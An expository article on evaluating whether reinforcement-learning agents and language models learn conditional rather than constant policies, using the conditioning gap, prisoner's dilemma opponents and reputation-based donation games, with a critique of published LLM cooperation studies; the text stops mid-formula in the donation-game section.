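# Testing whether an agent has learned conditional behaviour: degenerate and discriminative evaluation regimes

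## Constant and conditional policies, and how to measure the difference

An agent's *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each thing the agent may observe. A *constant policy* gives the same action whatever the agent observes, like a thermostat jammed on "heat". A *conditional*, or state-dependent, *policy* varies the action with the state of the world, the current observation or the history so far, as a working thermostat does with the temperature.

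A high benchmark score shows that an agent has learned conditional behaviour only if a policy that ignores the situation would score lower. On some benchmarks, such a policy does just as well. Researchers often report that a trained agent has learned a conditional strategy, such as cooperating only with partners who have cooperated before, and their usual evidence is a high benchmark score.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes the *state* of the world from the *observation*, which is the part of the state that reaches the agent, perhaps with noise. In a maze, the state includes the agent's position, but the agent observes only the view ahead. The same view of a door may fit many positions that each call for a different move. The *value* of a policy is the total reward an agent can expect from following it. Value is always defined for a particular *regime*, a fully specified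 evaluation setting made up of the environment, opponents, payoffs, starting conditions and rules of interaction. Changing any of these may also change which policy is best.

When there are few possible observations, a policy fits in a small table. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, study players who see their own reputation and their partner's, each either good or bad. That makes four situations with two possible actions in each, so there are sixteen policies. Two of these are constant (always cooperate and always defect), and the other fourteen are conditional.

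### The conditioning gap

Whether a regime can support a claim of conditional behaviour depends on one difference:

conditioning gap = V(best policy) − V(best policy in the restricted class)

The *restricted class* is the set of policies that lack the information whose use is being tested. The gap is the value of the best policy that may use everything the agent can observe, minus the value of the best restricted policy. It cannot be negative, because the full set of policies includes the restricted ones. If the gap is zero, some policy that ignores the information is optimal, and the regime is *degenerate*. If the gap is positive and large enough to measure, the regime is *discriminative*.

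The two adjectives come from *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026). Economists have long measured the difference in payoff between conditional and constant policies as the value of information. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines the value of a signal as the best expected payoff from acting on it minus the best from one fixed action. Suppose there are two equally likely states, a payoff of 1 for naming the right one, and a signal that is correct with probability q > 1/2. Acting on the signal gives an expected payoff of q and a fixed guess gives 1/2, so the signal is worth q − 1/2.

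Extra information can improve predictions a good deal, but it adds nothing to the score unless it changes which action is best. *Revelation Control* (Wang, 2026) shows that, for any finite menu of actions, extra information has zero value exactly when a policy that doesn't use it would still be optimal for someone who had it.

### Choosing the restricted class

The right comparison class depends on the claim. If the claim is that an agent adapts its action to each case, the class is the constant policies. Decision curve analysis is an established version of this comparison in medicine. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains it with a hypothetical study of prostate biopsies, in which a model that predicts each man's cancer risk is compared with two constant policies, biopsying everyone and biopsying no one.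 The model does best over most of the range of preferences, but changing only the payoffs, with the same patients and model, can make a constant policy better. Biopsying everyone is slightly better for a patient so worried about cancer that a 2% risk would justify a biopsy.

Constant policies are too weak a baseline for testing whether a walking robot uses its sensors. Holding one joint position will not make the robot walk, so beating that policy is almost no evidence that it uses them. Fixed action sequences, which engineers call open-loop control, are a better comparison. They set the action for each time step in advance, without any observations. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that such a sequence can solve a control task flawlessly when there are no disturbances.

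In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) tested a controller that swung each joint in a preset rhythm, regardless of the robot's state, on five standard simulated walking and swimming tasks. The controller had about a dozen adjustable numbers. It performed about as well as PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, but worse than SAC, a stronger one. A PPO-level score on these tasks is therefore poor evidence that an agent responds to what it senses. As expected, random pushes hurt the controller's performance, because it could not adjust to them.

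For claims about memory, the relevant class is policies that act only on the current observation. *RMBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, rates each task by the minimum number of past observations an optimal policy must retain. A task that scores zero is degenerate for memory, however hard it is otherwise.

The same reasoning applies to testing whether a model uses the images in a visual benchmark, where the restricted class is anything that can answer from the text alone. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the best of the 25 models tested, GPT-6-astra, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. Older benchmarks do much worse on this check. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and *MIRAGE* (2026) found that four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy without images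 across six widely used benchmarks.

These numbers are estimates of the gap and may be wrong. The score of a model run without its images is only a lower bound on what the best text-only policy could score, because nobody has trained the model to guess well. A thorough search for good blind policies might shrink the 47-point difference in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, but it could not enlarge the small differences in *MIRAGE* unless the models also got better with the images.

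### A partner who may be good or bad

A small example lets one compute the gap exactly. An agent meets a partner who is good with probability p and bad otherwise, and a label shows which. Helping a good partner gives a reward of 4, helping a bad one gives −2, and not helping gives 0. Meetings are independent, so the agent's actions don't affect the next partner.

The best conditional policy helps good partners only and earns 4p per meeting. Always helping earns 4p − 2(1 − p), which is 6p − 2. Never helping earns 0. Tossing a coin between the two constant policies only averages their values, so it cannot beat the better one. The gap is therefore 4p minus the larger of 6p − 2 and 0, which simplifies to

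conditioning gap = min(4p, 2 − 2p)

The term 4p is the gain from good partners that an agent forgoes if it never helps, and 2 − 2p is the loss from bad partners that it suffers if it always helps. The better constant policy is the one with the smaller shortfall. Wang proves the general result that, for any choice between two actions, the value of the information is the smaller of two sums: the total at stake in the cases that favour one action, and the total at stake in the cases that favour the other.

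| Chance of a good partner (p) | Help only the good | Always help | Never help | Gap | Better constant policy, as share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 94% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The gap peaks at p = 1/3, where the two constant policies tie, and vanishes at both ends.

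The row for p = 0.9 is the most worrying because that regime is close to degenerate. Suppose an evaluator runs the conditional policy and the always-help policy on separate random partners and wants the difference in average payoff to reach twice its standard error. This takes about 50 meetings per policy at p = 0.5 and about 470 at p = 0.9. An evaluation of a hundred meetings would therefore be adequate at p = 0.5 but nearly useless at p = 0.9, and the evaluator could not tell this from the rules of the game.

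Noise in the label can eliminate the advantage of a conditional policy. If p stays at 0.9 and the label is right 80% of the time, 18 good partners and 8 bad ones out of every 100 carry a "bad" label. Helping all 26 earns 72 − 16 = 56, so the best policy is to help everyone, whatever their label. The label is still informative, since a "bad" label lowers the chance that the partner is good from 90% to 69%, but the regime is fully degenerate unless the label is right more than about 95% of the time.

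Papers often report results as a percentage of a *reference score*, which may be the true optimum or just a convenient yardstick. These percentages obscure the difference between constant and conditional policies. At p = 0.9, an agent that has learned nothing about partners can score 94% of the optimum. The percentage also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to every payoff raises the better constant policy at p = 1/3 from 0% to 88% of the optimum, though no decision has changed. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) uses a more informative measure, the agent's shortfall from the optimum divided by the conditioning gap for constant policies. A score of 0 is optimal, and 1 is what the better constant policy achieves. An agent that earns 3.5 at p = 0.9 has 97% of the optimum but scores 0.5 on this measure, because it has captured half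 of what conditioning could add. In a degenerate regime the conditioning gap is zero, so the measure is undefined, which seems appropriate.

Averaging over regimes has a similar effect. Over p = 0.5, 0.9 and 1 together, always helping earns 8.4 of a possible 9.6 points, or 88%, which hides the regime where it earned only half the possible points. *Regime-level reporting* avoids this by giving scores, trivial baselines and observed behaviour for each regime separately.

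An agent with a perfect score in a degenerate regime may be following either a constant or a conditional policy. At p = 1, always helping and the rule "help the good, refuse the bad" both earn 4, because every partner is good. A perfect score there is therefore no evidence for or against conditional behaviour.

With an accurate label at p = 0.5, the regime separates conditional from constant policies cleanly. It does not test memory, because an agent that forgets every past meeting can still read the label and earn the full 2.

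### Scoring well, behaving conditionally, and being able to learn

"The agent learned to cooperate conditionally" can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the agent scored well, that its behaviour depends on the situation, or that the training method can produce such behaviour.

If an agent's score in a given regime beats the best restricted policy by more than chance allows, the agent's policy cannot belong to the restricted class. Failing to beat that policy does not show that the agent's policy is restricted, because a conditional policy can score lower than a constant one if it conditions imperfectly and the score penalises its errors. Sergeant John Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 are the classic example, and Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, gives the full counts. Finley made 2,803 yes-or-no forecasts, of which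 96.6% were correct. Forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time, as a critic noticed that same year. Yet Finley was plainly responding to the weather, since he forecast a tornado on 28 of the 51 occasions when one occurred and on only 72 of the 2,752 when none did. Random forecasts issued at the same rate would have caught about two tornadoes.

A *behaviour probe* tests directly whether behaviour is conditional, by changing the agent's input, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the output changes. This works in degenerate regimes too. *RAGEN-2* (2026) applies a related test to the written reasoning of language-model agents, measuring how often one can tell which of 64 prompts a piece of reasoning came from. If the reasoning has become a template that would fit any prompt, the success rate falls to about chance (1.56%). The test detects this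 without using the task score.

A probe can also reveal unnecessary conditioning. In the locomotion experiments, Raffin and colleagues found that SAC's performance dropped quickly when they added noise to a single sensor. SAC trained with that noise learned to ignore the sensor and still performed well, so the first agent was conditioning on a reading it did not need.

The claim about the method is the hardest to establish, and only a discriminative regime can test it properly, because a degenerate regime does not reward conditioning and a constant policy there is no failure. The word *collapse* is best kept for training that ends in a constant policy when a conditional one would have scored higher. Even then, there are several possible causes. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) separates the loss due to denying an agent memory from the loss due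 to the learning process itself. One set of agents saw only the current observation and another saw the last 32. Under one training setting the median costs were 0.3175 without the extra observations and 0.3165 with them; under another they were 0.2338 and 0.2265. The paper treats these differences as negligible. A better policy that used memory was available throughout, but the agents with 32 observations never found it. Giving an agent information therefore does not show that the method will learn to use it, or, as the paper puts it, "Input memory is not used memory." One failed run also does not show that the method can't learn to use the information, since changing that one training setting cut the median cost by more than a quarter for both kinds of agent.

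## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: why one opponent at a time tests little

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game for studying conditional cooperation. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, defecting always scores more, with 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Over many rounds with the same partner, cooperating can still earn a player more points in total, because the partner may respond to it later.

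To compare policies over many rounds, we add up their payoffs using a *discount factor* of 0.9, so each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. (An undiscounted game with a 90% chance of continuing after each round gives the same expected totals.) The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so 3 points in every round are worth 30.

### One opponent at a time

The two simplest opponents, always-cooperate and always-defect, play the same move whatever the agent does. The agent's choice therefore affects only the current round's payoff, and defecting is best against both opponents. It earns 50 instead of 30 against always-cooperate, and 10 instead of 0 against always-defect.

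*Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Against it:

- constant cooperation earns 3 a round, which is 30;
- constant defection earns 5 once and then 1 a round, which is 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14;
- alternating, starting with a defection, earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is 5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 26.3.

A single defection gains 2 points immediately but loses 3 in the next round, which are worth 2.7 now, so constant cooperation is the best reply. If the discount factor were below 2/3, the discounted loss would be smaller than the gain, and alternating between defection and cooperation would beat constant cooperation.

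The other opponents common in this literature also have constant best replies:

| Opponent | Always cooperate earns | Always defect earns | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 50 | defect |
| Always-defect | 0 | 10 | defect |
| Random: cooperates half the time | 15 | 30 | defect |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 | cooperate |
| Grim trigger: cooperates until the partner defects once, then always defects | 30 | 14 | cooperate |
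| Win-stay, lose-shift: opens with cooperation, repeats its move after scoring 3 or 5, switches after 0 or 1 | 30 | 31.1 | defect |

An agent trained against any one of these opponents can reach a perfect score without looking at what the opponent does. The same is true of any opponent that follows a known rule without randomness, because one can work out the whole game in advance and write down the best play as a fixed list of moves. Testing against a single opponent of this kind therefore cannot distinguish a conditional policy from a fixed sequence.

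### Two possible partners

Now suppose that the partner is tit-for-tat or always-defect with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which.

| Policy | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 26.3 | 5.3 | 15.8 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 19.5 |
| Defect once, then cooperate only with a partner that opened with cooperation | 29.3 | 10 | 19.65 |

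An agent playing tit-for-tat cooperates throughout with a tit-for-tat partner and earns 30. Against always-defect it earns 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The policy in the last row earns 5 from tit-for-tat in the first round, 0 in the second while tit-for-tat retaliates, and 3 a round from then on, for a total of 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. Against always-defect it never cooperates and earns 10. No policy beats its average of 19.65 across the two partners, because the partner's first move reveals its type whatever the agent does, and this policy makes the better first move and plays optimally afterwards.

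The conditioning gap for constant policies is 19.65 − 15 = 4.65, almost a quarter of the optimum. For fixed sequences it is about 3.9, since the best plan that ignores the partner is to alternate. Together, the two opponents make a discriminative regime, although neither tests conditional behaviour on its own. Tit-for-tat is slightly below optimal here, though most people would name it as the right answer. If an evaluator used its score as the reference, the best policy would score 100.8%.

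The proportions of partners matter, as they did for the labelled partners in the previous section. When 90% of partners play tit-for-tat, the best policy earns 27.9, only slightly more than the 27 earned by constant cooperation. The choice of opponents matters more. Any mixture of always-cooperate, always-defect and random is degenerate, because defecting is the best reply to all three. An equal mixture of tit-for-tat and always-cooperate is discriminative, but the agent can't tell these partners apart until it defects. An agent that defects twice, sees whether the partner retaliates, and then cooperates only if it did earns about 38.9, compared with 32 for constant defection.

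Studies of language models usually have the model play each opponent in a separate match. If the prompt is the same each time and doesn't identify the opponent, the matches together amount to a mixture, and the relevant baseline is the best constant policy across the whole set. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) is typical: four models each play ten-round games against tit-for-tat, random, always-cooperate and always-defect. Over ten undiscounted rounds, the constant policies earn the same totals as in the first table, so constant defection averages 26 and constant cooperation 18.75. Tit-for-tat averages about 22.7. Ranking by average score against these opponents would therefore place an agent that always defects above one that reciprocates.

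Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, play 50 thirty-round games against each of five opponents: always-cooperate, always-defect, random, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. At points in the model's written reasoning, they measured which opponent the model identified and which move it favoured. Against the random player, it ended up with the right opponent only 26% of the time, but the probability it gave the optimal move was 87%. Defecting was optimal whether or not the model identified the opponent correctly. Against tit-for-tat, where cooperating was optimal, the probability of the optimal move fell from 71% before reasoning to 35% after it.

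Constant defection would be optimal in every round against three of these opponents, in 29 of 30 rounds against grim trigger (once the first defection has triggered it), and in no rounds against tit-for-tat. An agent that always defected would therefore play optimally in 79% of rounds on average, and the model did so in 77%. The model's play was still conditional, because it tended to cooperate in the tit-for-tat rounds where it had identified its opponent.

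### What a cooperation rate hides

Papers in this field most often report the share of rounds in which a model cooperates, but very different policies can produce the same share. Over 100 rounds with each partner in the half-and-half mixture, an agent playing tit-for-tat cooperates 100 times with the tit-for-tat partner and once with always-defect, a rate of 50.5%. An agent that tosses a coin cooperates 50% of the time. In the discounted game, the tit-for-tat agent earns 19.5 and the coin-tossing agent about 14.6.

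Even a 100% cooperation rate against a copy of itself does not show which policy a model is following. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that five of twelve small open-weight models cooperated in every round of ten-round games against themselves. None of the five faced a defection, so their play fits tit-for-tat, grim trigger and constant cooperation equally well.

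The rate also depends on the partners. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 across 25 models. But nine, including Opus, faced only fixed strategies, while the other sixteen, including GPT-5 Nano, also played one another. The different partners could explain some of the 48-fold difference, though surely not most of it.

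Even the units of the payoffs can change the cooperation rate. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied every payoff by the same constant, ranging from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 37% to 45%. In the first round, when there was no partner behaviour to respond to, Grok's range was even wider, at 76 percentage points.

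### Measuring the response to the partner

A better approach is to compare behaviour after different events or with different partners, which can work even where the score is useless. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against random opponents that cooperated with varying probability. Defecting is the best reply to all of them, but a change in the model's play between opponents would still be evidence of conditioning. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) instead has the opponent switch strategy partway through a game, which allows a comparison of play before and after the switch.

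*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) defines two such measures. The first is the agent's rate of cooperation with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. The second, the drop after betrayal, is its rate of cooperation after a round of mutual cooperation minus its rate after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected. Both are zero for a constant policy. Each of five open-weight models played 50 thirty-round games against each of four partners, two generous and two extortionate. The partners cooperated with probabilities that depended on the previous round.

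| Model | Cooperation gap, generous minus extortionate | Drop after betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B (instruction-tuned) | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Qwen3-8B clearly responds to its partner. Llama responds too, but in the wrong direction, cooperating more after a betrayal. The paper's summary is that reasoning models adapt and instruction-tuned models don't. That is a broad claim to base on three reasoning models, one of which barely adapts, and two instruction-tuned models. Jung and colleagues also tested a one-sentence reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. It raised Qwen's cooperation gap to 0.80 but had almost no effect on Llama's (−0.10).

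The cooperation gap is sound evidence that an agent conditions its behaviour, but it does not measure how well the agent plays. The stricter of the two extortionate partners never cooperates after the agent has defected, and cooperates 54% or 69% of the time after the agent has cooperated, depending on the partner's own last move. These probabilities imply that steady cooperation with this partner earns about 1.9 points a round in the long run, while constant defection earns 1. Against the generous partners, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round and constant defection about 1.6 or 2.2. An agent that knew its partners and maximised its total score, as the prompt instructed, would therefore cooperate with all four until the last round and show no cooperation gap. Against the extortionate partners, the reasoning models mostly ended up near mutual defection, so their conditional behaviour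 lowered their scores. People also cooperate less with extortionate partners, and SODE uses human behaviour as its standard.

Han and colleagues split the response to the previous round into three parts. Write p(CD) for the probability that an agent cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected, and likewise for the other three outcomes, with the agent's own move first. Then:

reciprocity = ½ [p(CC) + p(DC) − p(CD) − p(DD)]

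persistence = ½ [p(CC) + p(CD) − p(DC) − p(DD)]

matching = ½ [p(CC) + p(DD) − p(CD) − p(DC)]

Reciprocity is the effect of the partner's last move, and persistence is the effect of the agent's own. Matching is the tendency to cooperate more when the two moves were the same than when they differed. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on the other two, while win-stay, lose-shift scores 1 on matching and 0 on the others. Constant policies score 0 on all three, and grim trigger scores ½ on each. SODE's drop after betrayal, p(CC) − p(CD), equals reciprocity plus matching, so it is 1 for tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift and does not distinguish them.

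In the experiment, five commercial models each played against themselves, for a total of 10,000 ten-round games across ten payoff scales and five languages. In all five models, persistence was larger than reciprocity, meaning that an agent's own last move predicted its next move better than its partner's last move did. The difference was modest for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reciprocity was positive in four models and negative in Qwen3 235B.

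This need not mean that any agent conditioned on its own last move. Suppose half the agents always cooperate, the other half always defect, and we pool their games. An agent that cooperated last round will then cooperate again, so measured persistence is 1, although every agent follows a constant policy. Something similar probably happened here, because the analysis pooled agents told they were cooperative with agents told they were selfish. The instruction strongly affected Qwen, which at the smallest payoffs cooperated about 90 percentage points *less* when told it was cooperative. Computing the contrasts separately for each instruction would remove this source of persistence.

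Affonso uses a simpler pair of numbers, which measure how often a model cooperates after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected. The data come from ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and other cooperation games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, and the rates for Gemini 3 Flash were 83.6% and 0.3%. These large differences are good evidence that both models respond to their partners. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated after either move (2.1% and 1.0%), and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%).

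Affonso also likens Opus to tit-for-tat and Gemini to grim trigger, because Gemini forgives less. Both strategies defect immediately after a partner defects, and they differ only once the partner has gone back to cooperating. Neither number isolates those rounds, so the comparison is doubtful.

An agent's behaviour can also depend on the round number rather than on its partner. The prompts announced the number of rounds, and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine and never in the tenth. An agent playing a fixed list of moves, whatever its partner did, could produce the same drop.

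### Reciting tit-for-tat

Many textbooks cover the prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat, so a language model may play tit-for-tat because its training text described the strategy. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models did better in the prisoner's dilemma than in three other social dilemmas, and they suspect that the game's frequency in training text may be one reason. Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied a model that mentioned tit-for-tat in its reasoning even though the prompt named neither the game nor the opponent's strategy.

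A model that plays tit-for-tat from memory is still following a conditional policy, because its moves depend on its partner's. Memorisation is an objection only to the stronger claim that the model derived its strategy from the payoffs and would therefore respond sensibly in an unfamiliar game.

Relabelling the actions is the usual precaution. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) used the letters J and F for cooperation and defection, and Affonso randomised both the letters and their order. This prevents a model from responding to the word "cooperate", but the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 still identify the game. Relabelling is more useful for catching a cruder problem, sensitivity to the prompt's wording or layout. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two actions, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points, which neither a recited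 nor a computed strategy explains.

Changing the payoffs is a stronger test if the change makes the familiar answer wrong. Bin Tareaf ran a version of the repeated game in which cooperating was the better move in every round, whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds, as if it could still gain by defecting. Three of the ten models with usable data showed some last-round defection, which looks like recitation. Passing this test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a model that always cooperates gets a perfect score. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar change, in which a prisoner who defects alone serves five years and the other goes free.

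Bin Tareaf's version of the ultimatum game has no such loophole. One player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. A responder who rejects normally gets nothing, but people still tend to reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, rejecting gave the responder 40 points, so a responder should refuse 33 or 37, which someone imitating human players would accept. Of the twelve models, only the one with reasoning training set its threshold correctly. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, an error that an aggregate rejection rate would not have shown.

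An agent may also be reciting if it cooperates equally often however long the game is likely to last, since the expected length determines whether cooperating is worthwhile. *CoopEval* found that changing the continuation probability made no difference to cooperation, and *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier studies with similar results. But *CoopEval* tested only probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and with its payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is the best reply to tit-for-tat at any probability above 1/2. A perfectly rational player facing tit-for-tat would not have changed its behaviour either, so the result is weaker evidence of recitation than it seems. A test would need to include a probability below 1/2, where the best reply changes.

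The choice of opponents can also distinguish an agent that recites a strategy from one that works out its reply. Against the mixture of tit-for-tat and always-cooperate, an agent that plays tit-for-tat never defects and earns 30 points. Constant defection earns 32, and an agent that tests its partner first can earn 38.9.

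## A donation game with reputations: how the opponents fix the best policy

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent responds to what its partner did to it. Under *indirect reciprocity*, it responds to what others have reported about a partner, and how it treats one partner affects how the others treat it. Lin and colleagues built a game of this kind to test whether a learning agent can find the best reply to a fixed population. They classify their settings as degenerate or discriminative.

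### The game

At each step, a matching rule picks a donor and a recipient. The donor sees the recipient's reputation and gives an amount a between 0 and 1. The donor loses c × a points and the recipient gains b × a. In these experiments b is 10 and c is usually 1. The recipient then sends a signal between 0 and 1 about the donor, which goes on the donor's public record. An agent's reputation is a summary of its record, such as the plain average of all the signals or one that gives recent signals more weight.

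Every agent therefore needs two policies. An *action policy* sets how much to give, and a *signal policy* sets what to report about a donor. One agent learns while the others follow fixed rules. The learner may train its action policy, its signal policy or both, and the experimenters fix by hand any policy it does not train. The learner's only reward is its own points. A signal earns no points directly and affects the learner's reward only by changing reputations.

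Most of the experiments have three agents. The learner is donor and recipient equally often, so it averages (b − c)/2 = 4.5 points per interaction if everyone gives in full. This is the reference score for populations of cooperators. When one of the two opponents never gives, the reference score is half that, 2.25.

### Opponents that report honestly

The simplest opponents send a signal equal to the gift they received and give each recipient an amount equal to its reputation. If the learner's average gift is a, its reputation settles at a, and the others give it the same amount in return. Its average payoff is then (b − c)a/2, which increases with a up to a = 1.

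In this regime, reputation depends only on the average gift, so a gift to a recipient with a bad reputation improves the learner's reputation exactly as much as the same gift to a recipient with a good one. The learner therefore has no reason to treat the two differently. Its best policy is to give everything to everyone, which makes the regime degenerate.

The best signal policy against these opponents is constant too. Suppose the learner's action policy is fixed, and it always gives each recipient an amount equal to the recipient's reputation. If the learner sends high signals about its partners, it will later give them more, they will rate it more highly, and it will receive more. Each extra point it gives this way brings back about ten, so the learner should send a signal of 1 whatever the donor gave.

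### Simple Standing and Stern Judging

Under honest reporting, a donor who refuses to help a known defector gets a bad reputation. More elaborate rules avoid this by taking the recipient's reputation into account. The best-known are the "leading eight", which Ohtsuki and Iwasa discovered. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) sets out all eight in full. When errors are rare, a population following any one of these rules cooperates almost completely, and a player who deviates earns less.

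Lin and colleagues use two of the eight as opponents, Simple Standing (L3) and Stern Judging (L6). Both tell a donor to give to good recipients and refuse bad ones, and their judgements differ in one case only:

| What the donor did | Honest reporting | Simple Standing (L3) | Stern Judging (L6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Refused a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
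| Gave to a bad recipient | good | good | **bad** |
| Refused a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

A simplified game shows how each rule affects the best reply. Every reputation is either good or bad, and the latest signal determines which. Opponents give the full amount to a learner with a good reputation and nothing to one with a bad reputation, so a good reputation earns the learner 10 more points than a bad one the next time it is a recipient.

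Giving to a good recipient costs 1 point and secures those 10 under all three rules. With a bad recipient, the rules come apart:

- Under honest reporting, giving still costs 1 and secures 10, so the learner should give.
- Under Simple Standing, the learner gets a good rating either way, so giving wastes 1 point.
- Under Stern Judging, giving costs 1 point and also forfeits the 10.

*When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* describes such rules by the probability of earning a good rating after giving to a bad recipient (q_C) and after refusing to give to one (q_D). In the simplified game, giving to a bad recipient is better than refusing only if b(q_C − q_D) > c. The left side is 10 for honest reporting, 0 for Simple Standing and −10 for Stern Judging.

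Strictly speaking, then, the best reply to Simple Standing is also conditional. Murase and Hilbe prove more generally that under any rule that keeps full cooperation stable, a good donor must refuse a bad recipient. If good donors helped everyone, a bad reputation would have no consequences, and nobody would have a reason to earn a good one. Yet Lin and colleagues classify action training against Simple Standing as degenerate and give full donation to everyone as the best reply.

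The classification is reasonable if bad recipients are rare. Let x be the share of recipients in bad standing. Giving only to good recipients earns 4.5 + 0.5x per interaction. Giving to everyone earns 4.5 under Simple Standing but 4.5 − 5x under Stern Judging, because every gift to a bad recipient puts the learner in bad standing. Never giving earns 5x under both rules.

| Share of bad recipients (x) | Give only to the good | Give to all, L3 | Give to all, L6 | Never give | Gap, L3 | Gap, L6 |
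|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.52 | 4.50 | 4.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 4.60 | 4.50 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 4.75 | 4.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The 4% row is the realistic one for an established population. Lin and colleagues simulated 100 agents who acted wrongly 5% of the time and judged wrongly 5% of the time, and about 96% of reputations ended up good under either rule. In that row, the gap for Simple Standing is less than half a percent of the optimum, which no experiment of this size would detect. Peña and colleagues make the same observation about evolution. When almost everyone is in good standing, the main difference between a player who helps everyone and one who discriminates is that the first also helps the rare bad partner.

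Stern Judging can produce a large gap, but it too requires enough recipients in bad standing. The best constant policy loses almost half of what is available when half the recipients are in bad standing, but only about 5% when 4% are.

### Opponents built for the purpose

Players of L3 and L6 decide how much to give based only on the recipient's reputation. The learner therefore has to maintain its own reputation through its gifts and can largely neglect its signals. To make signals matter, Lin and colleagues designed *ProudCoop*, which gives generously when its own reputation is high and stops giving when its reputation is low, whoever the recipient is. They paired it with *AllDefector*, which never gives. Both opponents rate donors by Simple Standing.

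Suppose the learner trains only its signals, and its fixed action policy gives each recipient an amount equal to the recipient's reputation. The learner should praise ProudCoop so that ProudCoop keeps giving to it, and condemn AllDefector to avoid wasting gifts on it. This earns (b − c)/4, the reference score. If the learner praises both, AllDefector's reputation is the average of the learner's signal of 1 and ProudCoop's signal of 0, so the learner gives AllDefector half a gift each time and earns (b − 1.5c)/4.

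At a cost of 1, constant praise earns 2.125 points instead of 2.25, a loss of about 6%. At a cost of 5, it earns 0.625 instead of 1.25, a loss of half. Lin and colleagues list the first setting as degenerate and the second as discriminative, although the opponents are the same in both.

If the learner also trains its action policy, conditional behaviour no longer helps against this pair. ProudCoop ignores the learner's reputation, so the learner can give nothing to anyone, praise everyone and collect b/4 = 2.5 points. Both policies are constant, and together they score more than the "reference" of 2.25.

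None of the opponents so far requires both policies to be conditional at once, and this is why Lin and colleagues built *HybridCoop*. It gives

gift = σ(10 × (0.5 r_own + 0.5 r_recipient − 0.5))

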